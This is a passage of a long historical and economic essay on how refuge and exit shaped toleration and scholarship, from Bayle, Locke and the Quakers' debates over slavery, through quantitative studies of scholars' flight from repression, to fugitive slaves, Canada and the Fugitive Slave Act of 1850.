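Bayle began publishing his main work on toleration, the *Philosophical Commentary*, in 1686. It attacks the practice of justifying forced conversion with a line from Luke's gospel, "compel them to come in". Bayle argued that force produces hypocrites, because it can make people attend Mass but cannot make them believe in it. He also argued that if the true church may persecute, every church will, because each believes it is the true one. Since no judge stands above the churches, the only workable rule is one they could all accept, which is toleration.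 He extended it to people who were sincerely mistaken.

Another Huguenot exile, the theologian Pierre Jurieu, thought this would ruin religion. He campaigned against Bayle for years, and in 1693 the Rotterdam magistrates took away Bayle's post but left him free to write. His *Historical and Critical Dictionary* came out in Rotterdam in 1697, and although the French authorities banned it, many French readers got copies.

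John Locke fled to Holland in 1683, when the English government was arresting associates of his late patron, the Earl of Shaftesbury. Two years later the English envoy put Locke on a list of people he wanted the Dutch to hand over. Locke hid with friends in Amsterdam, and the Dutch made little effort to find him. In hiding he wrote *A Letter Concerning Toleration*, which a printer in Gouda published in Latin in 1689. In it he attacked the principle that a ruler's faith binds his subjects. He argued that governments work by force and that force cannot produce belief. Even if it could, princes disagree about religion, so a person's salvation would depend on where he was born.

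Refuge helped Locke and Bayle in different ways. Locke had already drafted an essay with several of the same arguments in London in 1667, so exile gave him safety and perhaps a sense of urgency, but not the ideas. Bayle wrote his book in response to the forced conversions in France, and he probably could not have published it there.

Johnson and Koyama doubt that such books made the difference. In *Toleration, Persecution, and State Capacity* they point out that writers had defended toleration since the fourth century, and ask why Locke and Bayle found an audience when earlier authors had not. They argue that rulers' incentives had changed, because governments that wanted to raise more tax found it awkward to keep separate rules for each religious group. This may well explain why kings eventually adopted toleration, but it does not explain how the arguments for it survived until then, which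 was partly thanks to Dutch printers.

### Quakers and slavery in Pennsylvania

In Pennsylvania, persecuted people governed their own refuge. The Quakers, a movement that began in England around 1650, believed that God's light is present in every person. They refused to swear oaths, pay church tithes or fight. English courts imprisoned thousands of them, and magistrates in Boston hanged four. In 1681 Charles II settled a debt to the family of William Penn, a Quaker, by granting him the large tract of land that became Pennsylvania. Penn promised freedom of worship to everyone who believed in one God, and Quakers ran the colony's assembly for most of the next 75 years.

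Pennsylvania's Quaker settlers also bought slaves. In 1684 the ship *Isabella* landed about 150 Africans at Philadelphia, and the settlers quickly bought them. William Penn owned slaves, and by one historian's estimate, so did about 70% of the leading Quakers in the colony's early decades.

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, just outside Philadelphia, signed the first known collective protest against slavery in the English colonies, a short paper addressed to their fellow Quakers. Germantown's settlers were German- and Dutch-speaking families, many from Krefeld, a town that had itself sheltered religious minorities. The signers asked whether readers would want to be treated as slaves were, and argued that buying stolen people was no better than stealing them. They wrote that in Europe many suffered for conscience, and "here there are those oppressed which are of a black colour". They also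 warned that the news would shame the Quakers in Europe, and asked whether slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as their masters had to keep them enslaved.

The local meeting found the matter too weighty to decide and passed the paper upwards. The Yearly Meeting, the annual assembly that set rules for Quakers in the region, declined to judge it. Nobody punished the signers, but their paper was forgotten until 1844.

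The argument over slavery went on for almost 90 years. In 1693 followers of George Keith, a breakaway Quaker, published a pamphlet against slaveholding. It probably came from the press of William Bradford, who had moved to New York after Philadelphia's Quaker magistrates arrested him for printing Keith's earlier attacks. Pennsylvania was a refuge for dissenters, but it also produced exiles of its own, who could move to a neighbouring colony. In 1712 Pennsylvania's assembly tried to stop the import of slaves with a duty of £20 a head, but the government in London struck the law down.

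Individual critics kept raising the subject of slavery. Benjamin Lay, who had seen it in Barbados, came to the Yearly Meeting in 1738 with a bladder of red juice hidden in a hollow book. He ran the book through with a sword, spattering those nearby with mock blood, to show what slaveholders were doing. The meeting threw him out. John Woolman, a tailor from New Jersey, was gentler. He visited slaveholders at home and asked them to consider whether they could justify owning slaves, and he published an essay against slavery in 1754. By then far fewer leading Quakers owned slaves, so they had less to lose by condemning the practice.

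In 1758 the Yearly Meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business and sent Woolman and others to visit the owners. In 1776 it ordered the local meetings to expel members who refused to free their slaves. Quakers elsewhere were moving the same way:

| Year | Yearly Meeting | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1727 | London | Censures members who import slaves |
| 1758 | Philadelphia | Excludes buyers and sellers of slaves from its business |
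| 1761 | London | Makes slave trading grounds for expulsion |
| 1773 | New England | Tells members to free their slaves |
| 1776 | Philadelphia | Makes slaveholding grounds for expulsion |

These dates suggest that Quakers did not need a colony of their own to turn against slavery. London's Quakers expelled slave traders while living under a government that protected the trade, although few of them had slaves to give up. New England's Quakers were a minority and did own slaves, and they acted three years before Philadelphia's. In 1773 one of their local meetings expelled Stephen Hopkins, a former governor of Rhode Island, because he would not free a woman he owned. In the 1670s, before Pennsylvania existed, George Fox, the movement's founder, urged Quakers in Barbados to consider freeing their slaves after a term of years.

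Quakers could argue against slavery safely in Pennsylvania but not in Barbados, where the planters' assembly passed a law in 1676 against Quakers bringing slaves to their meetings and kept the sect under heavy pressure for the rest of the century. Philadelphia's critics of slavery risked losing their place in the meeting, but they could keep printing and preaching because no planter assembly could drive them out. English Quakers gained much of the same safety in 1689, when Parliament allowed Protestant dissenters to worship. By the eighteenth century, a reform that had once required emigration could also be pursued in England.

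Quaker rule had less to do with Pennsylvania's Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery of 1780. Many Quakers had left the assembly in 1756 rather than support a war, and during the Revolution most would not swear loyalty to the new state. George Bryan, a Presbyterian, led the campaign for the act, which passed 34 to 21. Independence mattered because London could no longer strike down such a law, as it had in 1712. Decades of Quaker persuasion probably helped too, since owners who had already freed their slaves had no reason to fight the bill.

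People who were already enslaved remained so for life if their owners registered them. The act freed children born to enslaved mothers after 1 March 1780, but only after they had served the mother's owner until the age of 28, so a girl born in 1781 might not be free until 1809.

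## Tests of whether repression drove thinkers abroad and whether moving helped them

Luther, Bayle and Locke all found shelter when they needed it. Three cases don't rule out luck, but the historian Joel Mokyr thinks it played little part. In *Mobility, Creativity, and Technological Development* (2005), he argued that Europe's original thinkers could move around the continent, "so that no single ruler could control them".

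He credits the divisions among Europe's authorities rather than any one tolerant country. To silence a heretic for good, they would all have had to agree on what heresy was and suppress it together, and after the Reformation they never did. Even Catholic leaders quarrelled with one another. In the 1550s Pope Paul IV fell out with the Habsburgs, the main Catholic power, and accused Cardinal Reginald Pole, who was leading the Catholic revival in England, of heresy.

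Mokyr gives ten examples of "successful rebels". Bernardino Ochino, a friar from Siena, fled the Roman Inquisition to Geneva, then moved to England, but had to leave when Mary Tudor became queen. Zurich later expelled him, Poland banished him in 1564 at the papacy's urging, and he died in Moravia. The philosopher Christian Wolff fared better. In 1723 the king of Prussia gave him 48 hours to leave or be hanged, so he took a post in Marburg, and in 1740 the next king invited him back.

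Mokyr's ten thinkers include Petrus Ramus, whom a mob murdered in Paris in 1572, and Tommaso Campanella, who spent 27 years in a Neapolitan jail. Mokyr treats Miguel Servetus, burned in Geneva in 1553, and Giordano Bruno, executed in Rome in 1600, as careless exceptions. Servetus is hard to dismiss as careless, because the Protestants of Geneva caught him soon after he escaped from a Catholic prison in France. Mokyr also picked the ten because their ideas survived, so their cases cannot show how often flight failed.

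Mokyr also counted how often 1,185 scientists and other creative people born between 1450 and 1750 moved. They averaged 3.7 moves in a lifetime. The average fell from 4.8 for those born between 1500 and 1550 to 3.3 for those born between 1650 and 1700, as one would expect if persecution was easing. But the count includes moves for study or work and moves within one country, and Mokyr says flight was not the main reason scholars travelled. De la Croix, Docquier and colleagues (2024), in *The Academic Market and The Rise of Universities*, found that scholars tended to gather at the best universities, much as they do now.

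### Departures after repression

Potrafke and Vaubel, who named the Hume-Montesquieu-Kant hypothesis, tested whether people emigrated in response to repression. They followed 401 well-known authors from twenty European countries who had published in favour of a liberal order, from 1660 to 1961. Of these, 197 emigrated at least once because of political repression, 41 emigrated only for other reasons, and 163 never emigrated.

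For each year of an author's adult life, they recorded whether the author left the country for any reason and whether one of four kinds of repressive event happened there. They then estimated how much each kind of event raised the chance of leaving that year, allowing for the author's occupation and age, the size of the countries, and incomes at home and abroad. A second estimate also allowed for any differences between decades that affected all countries.

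| Event | Rise in the yearly chance of leaving, in percentage points | The same, allowing for the decade |
|---|---|---|
| Restoration of an authoritarian monarchy | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Suppression of liberal protests | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Takeover by a totalitarian regime | 13.3 | 10.4 |
| Occupation by a foreign repressive power | 7.7 | 5.7 |

These are large effects. Even among authors who emigrated at some point, the average chance of leaving in any one year was about 2.5%, based on roughly 260 departures over 10,417 author-years. Most of those who responded to an event left within the same year, and almost all left within five years. The estimates may be a little low because some authors wanted to leave but could not. Ljubo Sirc, for example, was in a Yugoslav prison from 1947 to 1954 and got out of the country in 1955.

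The selection of authors is a weakness. Potrafke and Vaubel asked forty experts for names, and most of the experts belonged to the Mont Pélerin Society, a network of classical liberals, or came recommended by its members. Authors also had to be well known enough for an encyclopedia or Wikipedia to describe their lives, so a critic whom the police silenced before he had published much would not appear. The study also leaves out people who left for purely religious reasons, such as the Huguenots and Quakers, because it is limited to advocates of political liberty.

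Fragmentation had less influence on departures than repression did. Authors in small countries were more likely to leave, but extrapolating from the published estimate suggests that being in a country a tenth of the size raised the yearly chance by only about 0.4 percentage points. Part of that increase comes from how moves were counted, because before 1867 a writer who moved from one German principality to the next counted as an emigrant, while one who moved the same distance within France did not.

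Potrafke and Vaubel say their result supports one necessary assumption of the hypothesis, that repression drove talented people abroad. They did not test whether rulers then became less repressive. They suspect that losing merchants and inventors hurt rulers more than losing "highly respected but somewhat unruly social thinkers", and suggest that researchers study merchants and inventors next.

Mazzini accounts for five of the 220 departures that Potrafke and Vaubel attribute to repression, more than anyone else. His case shows that a count of departures reveals little about safety. After the Swiss expulsion order of 1836, he hid for half a year and then left for Paris, where the police arrested and imprisoned him before he could settle in London. Metternich's police in Vienna always found out where he was. In 1849, a few weeks after he returned to Switzerland, the Swiss arrested a Piedmontese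 spy who confessed that he had orders to kidnap Mazzini and take him to Turin. Switzerland ordered him expelled again in 1853 and 1869.

In the data, all five of Mazzini's moves count as exits, although his hosts forced some of them. His life is still good evidence for Mokyr's view. His home state never carried out its death sentences against him, because whenever he lost one refuge he could move to another. He died in Italy in 1872, and 100,000 people came to his funeral in Genoa.

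### What moving did for scholars

Leaving might save a thinker's life but ruin his work if he arrived without books or a salary. In the slides *Political Fragmentation, Forced Mobility, and Knowledge Accumulation in Europe before 1800* (May 2026), Becker, de la Croix and colleagues studied 69,810 scholars who taught at European universities between 1000 and 1800. Only 7.3% ever moved between institutions. The researchers rated each scholar's productivity with an index of eleven measures, including the length of his Wikipedia page and the number of his titles in library catalogues. Nearly three-quarters of the scholars score zero, and Luther scores highest, at 19.7.

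Movers did much better than stayers. About 63% of movers have a score above zero, against 25% of stayers. But good scholars probably received more offers, so they might have done better even without moving. Becker and colleagues therefore looked for unplanned moves, using three kinds of shock: a battle within 20 kilometres, a plague outbreak within 20 kilometres, and a new ruler. Athanasius Kircher, for example, was teaching mathematics at Würzburg in 1631 when Protestant forces captured the city and his college closed. He fled to Avignon and later had a long career in Rome.

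Their headline figure is that forced moves raised productivity by 40%. They get there in two steps. A nearby battle raised mobility by 0.055, measured as the logarithm of one plus the number of moves. Each additional unit of mobility raised the productivity score by 9.229. Multiplying the two and dividing by the average score of 1.261 gives

0.055 × 9.229 / 1.261 ≈ 0.40

One slide gives this 40% as the gain for scholars "ever forced to move", but it is the average gain for all scholars near a battle, most of whom stayed where they were. The calculation also uses the wrong average score as its base. That average covers all 69,810 scholars, while the regression uses only the 45,269 whose birthplace is known. Their average score is 1.838, which makes the gain 28%. The same calculation gives about 39% for a new ruler, the shock closest to repression. After one such change, when the Elector died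 in 1583, the Lutheran theologian Philipp Marbach had to leave Heidelberg, and he eventually took a chair in Strasbourg.

The estimate is much larger for a scholar who moved once because of a battle. One move adds 0.69 to the mobility measure, so it would add about 6.4 points to his score. That is more than the average of 4.8 among scholars who have any score. A simple comparison of movers and stayers in the same group gives about 1.4 points. Becker and colleagues suggest that the scholars whom shocks forced out may have been the ones with the most to gain from moving.

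Lifespan could also explain part of the gap. A scholar with a long career had more time to live through a battle, change posts and publish. The main regression adjusts for century, state and field but not for lifespan. A second analysis, which follows the same scholars decade by decade, is more persuasive. Those who moved after their first shock published more in later decades than those who stayed, and they had not been more mobile beforehand. The scholars who moved may have had better friends elsewhere, so this evidence is not conclusive, but it makes it likely that moving helped them.

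The slides end with a much bolder claim, that without these extra moves the Scientific Revolution "would have been delayed by centuries". It comes from a model. In it, each young scholar learns from the older scholars he meets and keeps the best of what he learned. Moving lets him meet more of them but leaves less time with each. If scholars hold *n* posts on average, knowledge grows from one generation to the next by the factor

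φ(*n*) = *n*^(1/α) × τ × *v*^κ

where *v* is the number of years spent in each post. The slides estimate α at about 1.54 and κ at about 0.34 from data. They do not estimate τ, which sets how much a scholar learns in a given time. They choose τ so that φ(1) = 1, which means that if nobody ever moved, knowledge would never grow.

An example with invented numbers of posts shows how much depends on that choice. If shocks raise the average number of posts from 1.10 to 1.15, then with the slides' parameters knowledge grows by about 4.2% per generation instead of 2.8%. After ten generations, a Europe without shocks would need nearly five more, or about 140 years, to reach the same level. If scholars who never moved could still add 5% per generation through their own work and reading, the benefit from moving would be the same. But knowledge would grow faster in both cases, and the delay would fall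 to less than two generations, or about 50 years.

Scholars who stayed probably still contributed something. In the model, people learn only by meeting, but ideas also travelled in books. Galileo spent his last years under house arrest, but according to VoxEU, smugglers got his banned *Discorsi* out of Italy and it appeared in Leiden in 1638.

The model also compares the actual Europe, which had wars, plagues and changes of ruler, to a Europe without them, but it does not compare a fragmented Europe to a united one. As a next step, Becker and colleagues list a comparison with China, where wars and new rulers were rarer.

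### Italy under the Inquisition

When scientists fled the Inquisition, their departure could harm the places they left. Pope Paul III founded the Roman Inquisition in 1542, and its tribunals spread across most of the Italian peninsula. In Padua, the surgeon Niccolò Buccella was dissecting corpses with his students. In 1571 the Inquisition threatened to arrest him, and he fled to what is now Romania and then to Poland, where he became the king's doctor. Leaving worked out well for Buccella, but his students lost their teacher.

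Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2023), in *Science under Inquisition*, tried to measure both effects using biographies of 11,550 notable people born between 1454 and 1618. In their model, a talented young person chooses whether to become a scientist, knowing that he can move later. The Inquisition could discourage him by threatening scientists, by making science disreputable where he grew up, or by driving away the people who would have trained him.

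They found that the Inquisition's presence cut the chance of a scientist staying in or moving to a state by almost 11 percentage points. The loss of teachers had a slower effect. If the share of scientists among a birthplace's notable people rose from none to all, a young person's chance of becoming a scientist would rise by about 13 points. A three-point fall in that share would lower the next generation's chance by less than half a point, although such losses add up over several generations. They found no clear effect from disrepute.

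In all, Dewitte and colleagues estimate that 10.6% of notable Italians went into science, compared with 13.9% had there been no Inquisition, a fall of 24%. They think the rest of Europe lost scientists too. Other countries received Italian refugees, but fewer Italians trained as scientists, and some of those deterred would have emigrated even without the Inquisition. In the model, scientists made up 11.3% of notable people outside the Inquisition's reach, compared with 12.2% had it not existed.

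These results depend heavily on how the model is built. In a version from the previous year, Dewitte, Drago and colleagues (2022) reported a fall from 16% to 12%, found a small effect from disrepute, and expected other countries to gain from the refugees. Both versions find a fall of about a quarter within Italy, so that result deserves more trust than the loss to the rest of Europe. The loss also seems to conflict with *The Fall of Constantinople and the Rise of the West* (Link 2023), which found that Greek migrants in an earlier exodus brought more notable talent and more inventions to the cities where they settled. But a city can gain from refugees while Europe as a whole loses, because the persecution that drives them out also stops others from entering their field.

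The church banned books as well as threatening people. Blasutto and de la Croix (2023) studied these bans in *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy*. According to Dewitte and colleagues' summary of an earlier draft, censored authors were on average better than uncensored ones. Historians are more cautious about the effects of repression. In 2016 Mokyr himself thought it far from clear that fear of the church had caused the decline of science in Catholic Europe, and Leitão (2020), in *Inquisition and science*, judged that research on the question was still at an early stage.

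### Borders near and far

If Mokyr is right, places surrounded by many states should have produced more original thinkers than places deep inside a large one. Cabello (2026), in *Divided into progress!*, tested this for European cities between 1100 and 1900. He measured how politically divided the land around each city was, within radii of 100 to 500 kilometres. His measure is one minus the sum of the squares of each state's share of the land. It is 0 if a single state holds everything and 0.75 if four states hold equal parts. He then counted each city's intellectuals and artists per head, weighting each person by the length of their Wikipedia page. When a person's whereabouts were unclear, he split their weight between the possible cities. For 1611, Prague and Linz each get half the weight of the astronomer Johannes Kepler.

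Cities in more fragmented regions had more creative growth in times of religious peace and declined less when rulers persecuted people. Cabello attributes the first result to peaceful competition, in which rival states and churches founded universities, and the second to failed persecution. In further checks, fragmentation of the wider state system still predicts creativity, but fragmentation close to the city does not. This remains true when he leaves out Italy.

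Mazzini's experience suggests that a single nearby border may not be enough. Geneva, right next to France, gave way under pressure, so he needed refuges further off. Not all refugees went far, though. Cabello mapped where Jews born in Portugal, Italy and Germany between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries ended up, and many of those from Italy and Germany stayed among the Italian or German states.

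He also treats the rise of Charles V as a natural experiment, because no one had planned for one man to inherit so much of Europe, and creativity slowed afterwards. But the Reformation began at nearly the same time, and the religious conflict that followed could have slowed creative work whoever was emperor. He gives more telling evidence from Spain, where the crown banned its Castilian subjects from studying abroad in 1559 and extended the ban to Aragon in 1568. The rulers evidently thought foreign universities were dangerous to them.

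Borders also obstruct people who are not persecuted. Delabastita, Hoste and Maes (2026), in *Political fragmentation and the spatial allocation of human capital*, used places of birth and death to trace how academics, artists, clergy, inventors and merchants moved between European regions from 1500 to 1800. Migration between two regions was on average 172% higher when both belonged to the same realm. When two regions came under one ruler, migration between them was a little over 40% higher after fifty years and 90% higher after a century, compared with pairs that stayed divided. Migration had followed the same trend in both groups of pairs before the change, so the border itself was probably holding people back.

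Most of those additional moves would have been useless to a dissenter because they ended within the same ruler's reach. But the finding matters for the claim that mobility made Europe inventive. Fragmentation produced the wars that forced some scholars to move, but it also discouraged many others from making ordinary moves. Nobody has yet shown that Europe's thinkers moved more overall than they would have under one government. The evidence that fragmentation gave persecuted people somewhere to go is stronger than the evidence that it made everyone more mobile.

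### Fame and moral reform

A long list of publications shows that a refugee lived and was able to work, and the evidence suggests that refuges often let people write and publish. But the length of the list doesn't measure whether the writing was humane. Every title in a library catalogue raises Luther's score, including the 1543 pamphlet in which he urged rulers to burn synagogues. Marbach's surviving works are attacks on rival theologians. Mokyr quotes Melanchthon, who owed his own freedom to a defiant prince, calling on wise rulers to "tame the unrestraint of men's minds" because Copernicus had claimed that the earth moves.

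Potrafke and Vaubel's study of writers who argued for liberty comes closest to the moral question. But they defined liberty as freedom from state interference or a right to take part in politics, and a writer could defend both while accepting slavery. Locke, for example, held shares in the Royal African Company, which shipped slaves across the Atlantic.

Many moral dissenters, like the four signers of the Germantown protest, would have no score because they were not university teachers. Cabello's finding that fragmented regions later had more religious diversity is more relevant here, although a region can contain several faiths because each small state enforces its own.

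A direct test would compare when different countries stopped practices such as executing heretics with how easily their people could leave. Potrafke and Vaubel would have liked to compare freedom and emigration across countries over the past five centuries, but comprehensive data on either do not exist, so they studied individual authors.

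## Fugitive slaves, the free states and Canada

Governments often lost little when a heretic or philosopher left, but an American slaveholder lost a great deal when a slave escaped. In the 1850s a healthy young man sold for $1,000 or more, roughly three years' wages for a labourer. If departures push people in power to behave better, the effect should have been strong here. But slaveholders could also try to make escape harder, and they had an unusual advantage because the free states shared a constitution and a Congress with the slave states.

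### How free soil arose

Free soil is territory whose law does not recognise slavery. The idea owed much to a 1772 London case in which the judge Lord Mansfield freed James Somerset, whose owner was holding him on a ship bound for Jamaica. Mansfield ruled that slavery could exist only where a specific law supported it, and England had no such law.

Over the next three decades the northern American states abolished slavery one by one. Vermont's constitution banned it in 1777, Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition act in 1780, and New Jersey was the last to pass one, in 1804. In 1787 Congress barred slavery from the land north of the Ohio River, which later became Ohio, Indiana, Illinois and their neighbours. The same article let owners recover slaves who fled there, so the ban protected residents better than runaways. It did not make Black residents equal. Pinsker notes in *After 1850* (2018)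 that Illinois tried to keep free Black people from moving in, although it also punished anyone who kidnapped those already there.

Upper Canada, the British colony in what is now southern Ontario, passed its own act in 1793, after an owner tied up an enslaved woman named Chloe Cooley and took her across the Niagara River to sell her. The act banned the import of slaves, so a slave arriving from elsewhere became free. It also freed the children of enslaved mothers at 25, but it freed nobody already enslaved in the colony. For some years people escaped in both directions. In 1807 a judge in Detroit refused to return two people who had fled from an owner in Upper Canada.

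When the American government asked for the return of fugitive slaves in 1819, Upper Canada's chief law officer, John Beverley Robinson, replied that the colony had "adopted the Law of England", as House Divided recounts. On that view, people were free once they arrived, whatever their status had been before. Parliament passed an act in 1833 that ended slavery in most of the empire, including the rest of British North America, from August 1834.

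### Who could escape

In early September 1850 Peter Green, aged 23, left Newport in western Virginia, hoping to reach Richmond and then a free state. He carried an atlas, pen and ink, a note of the mileage, and forged papers stating that he was free. He got about a hundred miles, to Lynchburg, where someone stopped him as he tried to buy a train ticket.

In *The Fugitive Slave Law*, Blackett (2018) tells Green's story alongside more successful ones. At Christmas 1848 Ellen Craft, who could pass as white, dressed as a sick planter and travelled openly from Georgia to Pennsylvania in four days, with her husband William posing as her slave. Three months later Henry Brown had friends nail him into a crate and ship it to Philadelphia.

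Few slaves could attempt to escape. *The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Hummel and Weingast, 2006) cites samples in which 70 to 80% of runaways were able-bodied men in their prime. Mothers rarely left, because they would have had to carry small children or abandon them. Distance mattered just as much. Someone in South Carolina had to cross hundreds of miles of hostile country, while Delaware, Maryland, Virginia, Kentucky and Missouri accounted for more than half of permanent escapes, though they held less than a quarter of all slaves in 1860.

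Fugitives usually first got help near the border or after crossing it. The Underground Railroad, as it became known in the 1840s, consisted largely of local vigilance committees, generally led by free Black northerners. The committees hid new arrivals, bought tickets, watched for slave catchers and found lawyers. Harriet Tubman, who had escaped from Maryland, went back about thirteen times and brought out some seventy people. Southern editors preferred to blame escapes on white northern agents, whom they accused of persuading contented slaves to run.

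Runaways could still be caught after crossing the border. In August 1850 slave catchers captured five of a group of seven runaways from Maryland in Shrewsbury, Pennsylvania, one mile north of the border. The chance of escaping permanently, *q* in the leaving formula, was therefore the chance of reaching free soil multiplied by the chance of staying free there. Southern patrols could lower the chance of reaching free soil, and staying free depended on northern law and northern neighbours.

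### How many got away

The United States census recorded 1,011 permanent escapes in 1850, out of 3.2 million slaves, and 803 in 1860, out of nearly 4 million. Hummel and Weingast treat these figures as a minimum. The historians John Hope Franklin and Loren Schweninger estimate that more than 50,000 people ran away each year, but most of them returned or were caught within a few weeks or months. Wingert (2023), in *Fugitive Slave Renditions and the Proslavery Crisis of Confidence in Federalism, 1850–1860*, estimates that 1,000 to 3,000 a year reached the North. Pinsker counts about 1,250 successful escapes after 1850 in the surviving records of the committees in Philadelphia, New York and Boston alone.

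The numbers for Canada are more contested. Historians long accepted that about 40,000 Black people lived in Canada West (formerly Upper Canada) in 1860, and that three-quarters were fugitives or their children. Wayne, in *The Black Population of Canada West*, counted 17,053 in the handwritten returns of the 1861 census. The clerks who compiled the published total of 11,223 had missed many of these people. Allowing for households that the census-takers overlooked and for people passing as white, Wayne puts the most likely maximum at about 23,000.

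Wayne used the balance of men and women to estimate how many were fugitives. Of the people who named a slave state as their birthplace, 324 were men and 197 were women. He assumed that free migrants included equal numbers of each, so the surplus of 127 men must have come from the fugitives. He also assumed that three-quarters of fugitives were men, or two more men than women in every four. There were therefore about 254 fugitives among these 521 people, or 49%. Extending the estimate to everyone born in the United States, and then to the whole Black population, gives slightly under 20%, or around 3,400 fugitives.

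That estimate depends heavily on the assumption that three-quarters of the fugitives were men. If only 65% of the fugitives in Canada were men, the same calculation puts fugitives at 81% of the southern-born and about a third of the whole Black population. Women may well have made up a larger share of the runaways who reached Canada than of runaways in general, since some had lived in the North for years and then moved on with their families. Wayne's count of the population is more reliable than his estimate of how many were fugitives.

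Most fugitives stayed in the United States. Pinsker calculates from Wayne's work that at most 8,500 Black Americans, free or fugitive, moved to Canada West in the 1850s, while about 250,000 free Black people remained in the northern states. Fear still led to sudden departures. In April 1861, a month after Abraham Lincoln became president, The Liberator's *Fugitive Slaves flee to Canada* reported that 106 fugitives had left Chicago in one night and that 306, mostly from Illinois, had left Detroit within a few days.

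### From the fugitive clause to Prigg

Americans used the word "rendition" for the legal return of an alleged fugitive to a claimant. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, two South Carolina delegates asked that states be required to deliver up fugitive slaves "like criminals". Northern delegates did not want to pay for it, and Roger Sherman of Connecticut said the public had no more business seizing a slave than a horse.

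The delegates settled on the clause that Baker, in *Fugitive Slave Act of 1850*, identifies as the act's constitutional source. It barred a free state from using its own laws to release a person who owed labour in another state, and required that the person be returned when the owner claimed them. It did not specify who had to return them, although the neighbouring clause on criminals named the state governor.

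Congress filled part of the gap with the Fugitive Slave Act of 1793, which let an owner or agent seize a suspected runaway, take him before a federal judge or local magistrate, and get a certificate to remove him. The accused had no right to a jury. Anyone who hid a fugitive or obstructed the seizure risked a civil penalty of $500 but no prison sentence. Slaveholders still depended on northern magistrates and jails.

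Northern legislatures responded with personal liberty laws, which punished kidnapping and gave alleged fugitives some legal protection. Pennsylvania passed one in 1788 and a stronger one in 1826. In 1837 Edward Prigg, a Maryland constable, seized Margaret Morgan and her children in Pennsylvania without the certificate that state law required, and a Pennsylvania court convicted him of kidnapping.

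The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in *Prigg v. Pennsylvania* (1842). Justice Joseph Story held that an owner could recapture a slave in any state if he did it without violence or a breach of the peace, and that states could not obstruct him. But he also held that enforcement was the federal government's duty, so states did not have to lend their judges, constables or jails.

Massachusetts in 1843 and Pennsylvania in 1847 barred their officials from helping to return fugitive slaves. The federal government employed hardly anyone who could do the work, so returning fugitives became difficult. In 1847 the Virginia politician Charles James Faulkner complained to John C. Calhoun that slaves were leaving "in gangs of tens and twenties" and that owners gave up hope of recovering them once they crossed into Pennsylvania.

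### The Act of 1850

Senator James Mason of Virginia introduced a new fugitive slave bill in January 1850, and it became part of the Compromise of 1850, which also admitted California as a free state. Northern senators wanted accused fugitives to have a jury trial where they were living, and Henry Clay of Kentucky suggested a jury trial in the state they were accused of fleeing. Mason rejected both proposals. When a colleague proposed that owners post a bond so that returned people could claim their freedom in a southern court, Mason objected that owners usually found it necessary to "dispose" of them, meaning sell them.

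The table lists the Act's ten sections beside what happened in practice. The right-hand column draws on Pinsker and on Wingert's new database of federal cases.

| Sections | What the Act provided | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | Federal court officers called commissioners could issue warrants and certificates, and "all good citizens" had to help when asked | About forty commissioners heard cases in the whole decade; Mason had wanted one to three in every northern county |
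| 6 | The owner proved his claim with papers from a court at home, the accused could not testify, and no other court could interfere | At least two-thirds of the accused had lawyers, and Black witnesses testified in at least 10% of hearings |
| 7 | Helpers faced a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, and damages of $1,000 for each fugitive | Courts convicted very few people; one in Indiana served an hour, in the courtroom |
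| 8 | A commissioner earned $10 for returning someone and $5 for releasing them | Commissioners returned 107 of 135 people |
| 9 | Marshals could hire as many guards as they needed, at federal expense | One trip from Harrisburg to Maryland cost over $233, and auditors began to question the bills |
| 10 | An owner could register an escape at home, and the record was conclusive in later hearings | Lawyers argued over whether the description fitted the prisoner |

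The Act had no time limit, so it applied to people who had lived in the North for decades. It also endangered people who had never been slaves. In December 1850 the Philadelphia commissioner, Edward Ingraham, sent Adam Gibson to Maryland, where the slaveholder said Gibson was the wrong man.

Many commissioners did not want to handle fugitive slave cases. One in Detroit admitted that he would lose money and reputation if he issued a warrant. When two Kentuckians arrived at the office of Phineas Wilcox in Columbus, Ohio, he locked the door and galloped out of town. Four officials accounted for half of all renditions. Richard McAllister of Harrisburg, who sent back fifteen people, lost his legal practice and his standing in his church, and nearly lost his house to arson.

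Recovering fugitives was also expensive for slaveholders. One Virginian spent $1,450 to recover two people, whom he then sold for $1,500. Wingert argues that most owners read about such cases and did not pursue the people who had escaped.

Historians disagree about how well the Act worked, partly because they measure different things. Stanley Campbell, whose 1970 count was standard for decades, found 332 people whom owners or officials had seized, and Hummel and Weingast note that almost 90% of them were returned to slavery. Wingert removed double counting and private seizures and found 135 federal cases, 79% of which ended in a return to slavery. Both percentages cover only people who had been caught. Pinsker estimates that people who reached the North were at least ten times more likely to stay free than to be sent back.

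### Escape risk and the price of slaves

Slave prices offer another way to measure the Act's effect, because buyers paid less for a person who might run. Hummel and Weingast use this formula, where *p* is the chance that a slave escapes for good in any one year and 0.10 is the interest rate:

price with risk = price without risk × (1 − *p*) × 0.10 / (0.10 + *p*)

An enslaved man who would sell for $1,200 with no risk of escape would sell for $1,080 if the risk were 1% a year, and for $760 if it were 5%. Across the South the risk was about 0.03% and hardly affected prices. Hummel and Weingast estimate that the risk for men of prime age in Delaware was 5.68% in 1850, although Delaware had so few slaves that a handful of escapes could change the figure greatly. In Missouri it was 0.34%.

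Slave prices differed in the way the formula predicts. Young men in Richmond, Virginia, usually sold for about 10% less than in Charleston, South Carolina. But the escape rates recorded in the census can explain only part of that gap. Virginia's rate was lower than Missouri's, and even Missouri's would reduce a price by less than 4%. Either the census missed most escapes or better cotton land further south accounts for much of the difference.

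*Slave Escape, Prices, and the Fugitive Slave Act of 1850* (Lennon 2016) uses the Act as a natural experiment. The Act strengthened owners' rights everywhere, but this mattered most near the free states. Lennon estimates that it raised slave prices in the northern slave states by up to 35% relative to the southern ones. The result held up when he tested false dates for the Act. He also found that newspapers carried fewer advertisements for runaways and that owners offered smaller rewards.

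The three findings together suggest that buyers thought escape had become less likely to succeed, which corresponds to a lower *q* in the leaving formula. If owners had advertised less and offered smaller rewards because they had given up hope of recovering anyone, prices would not have risen.

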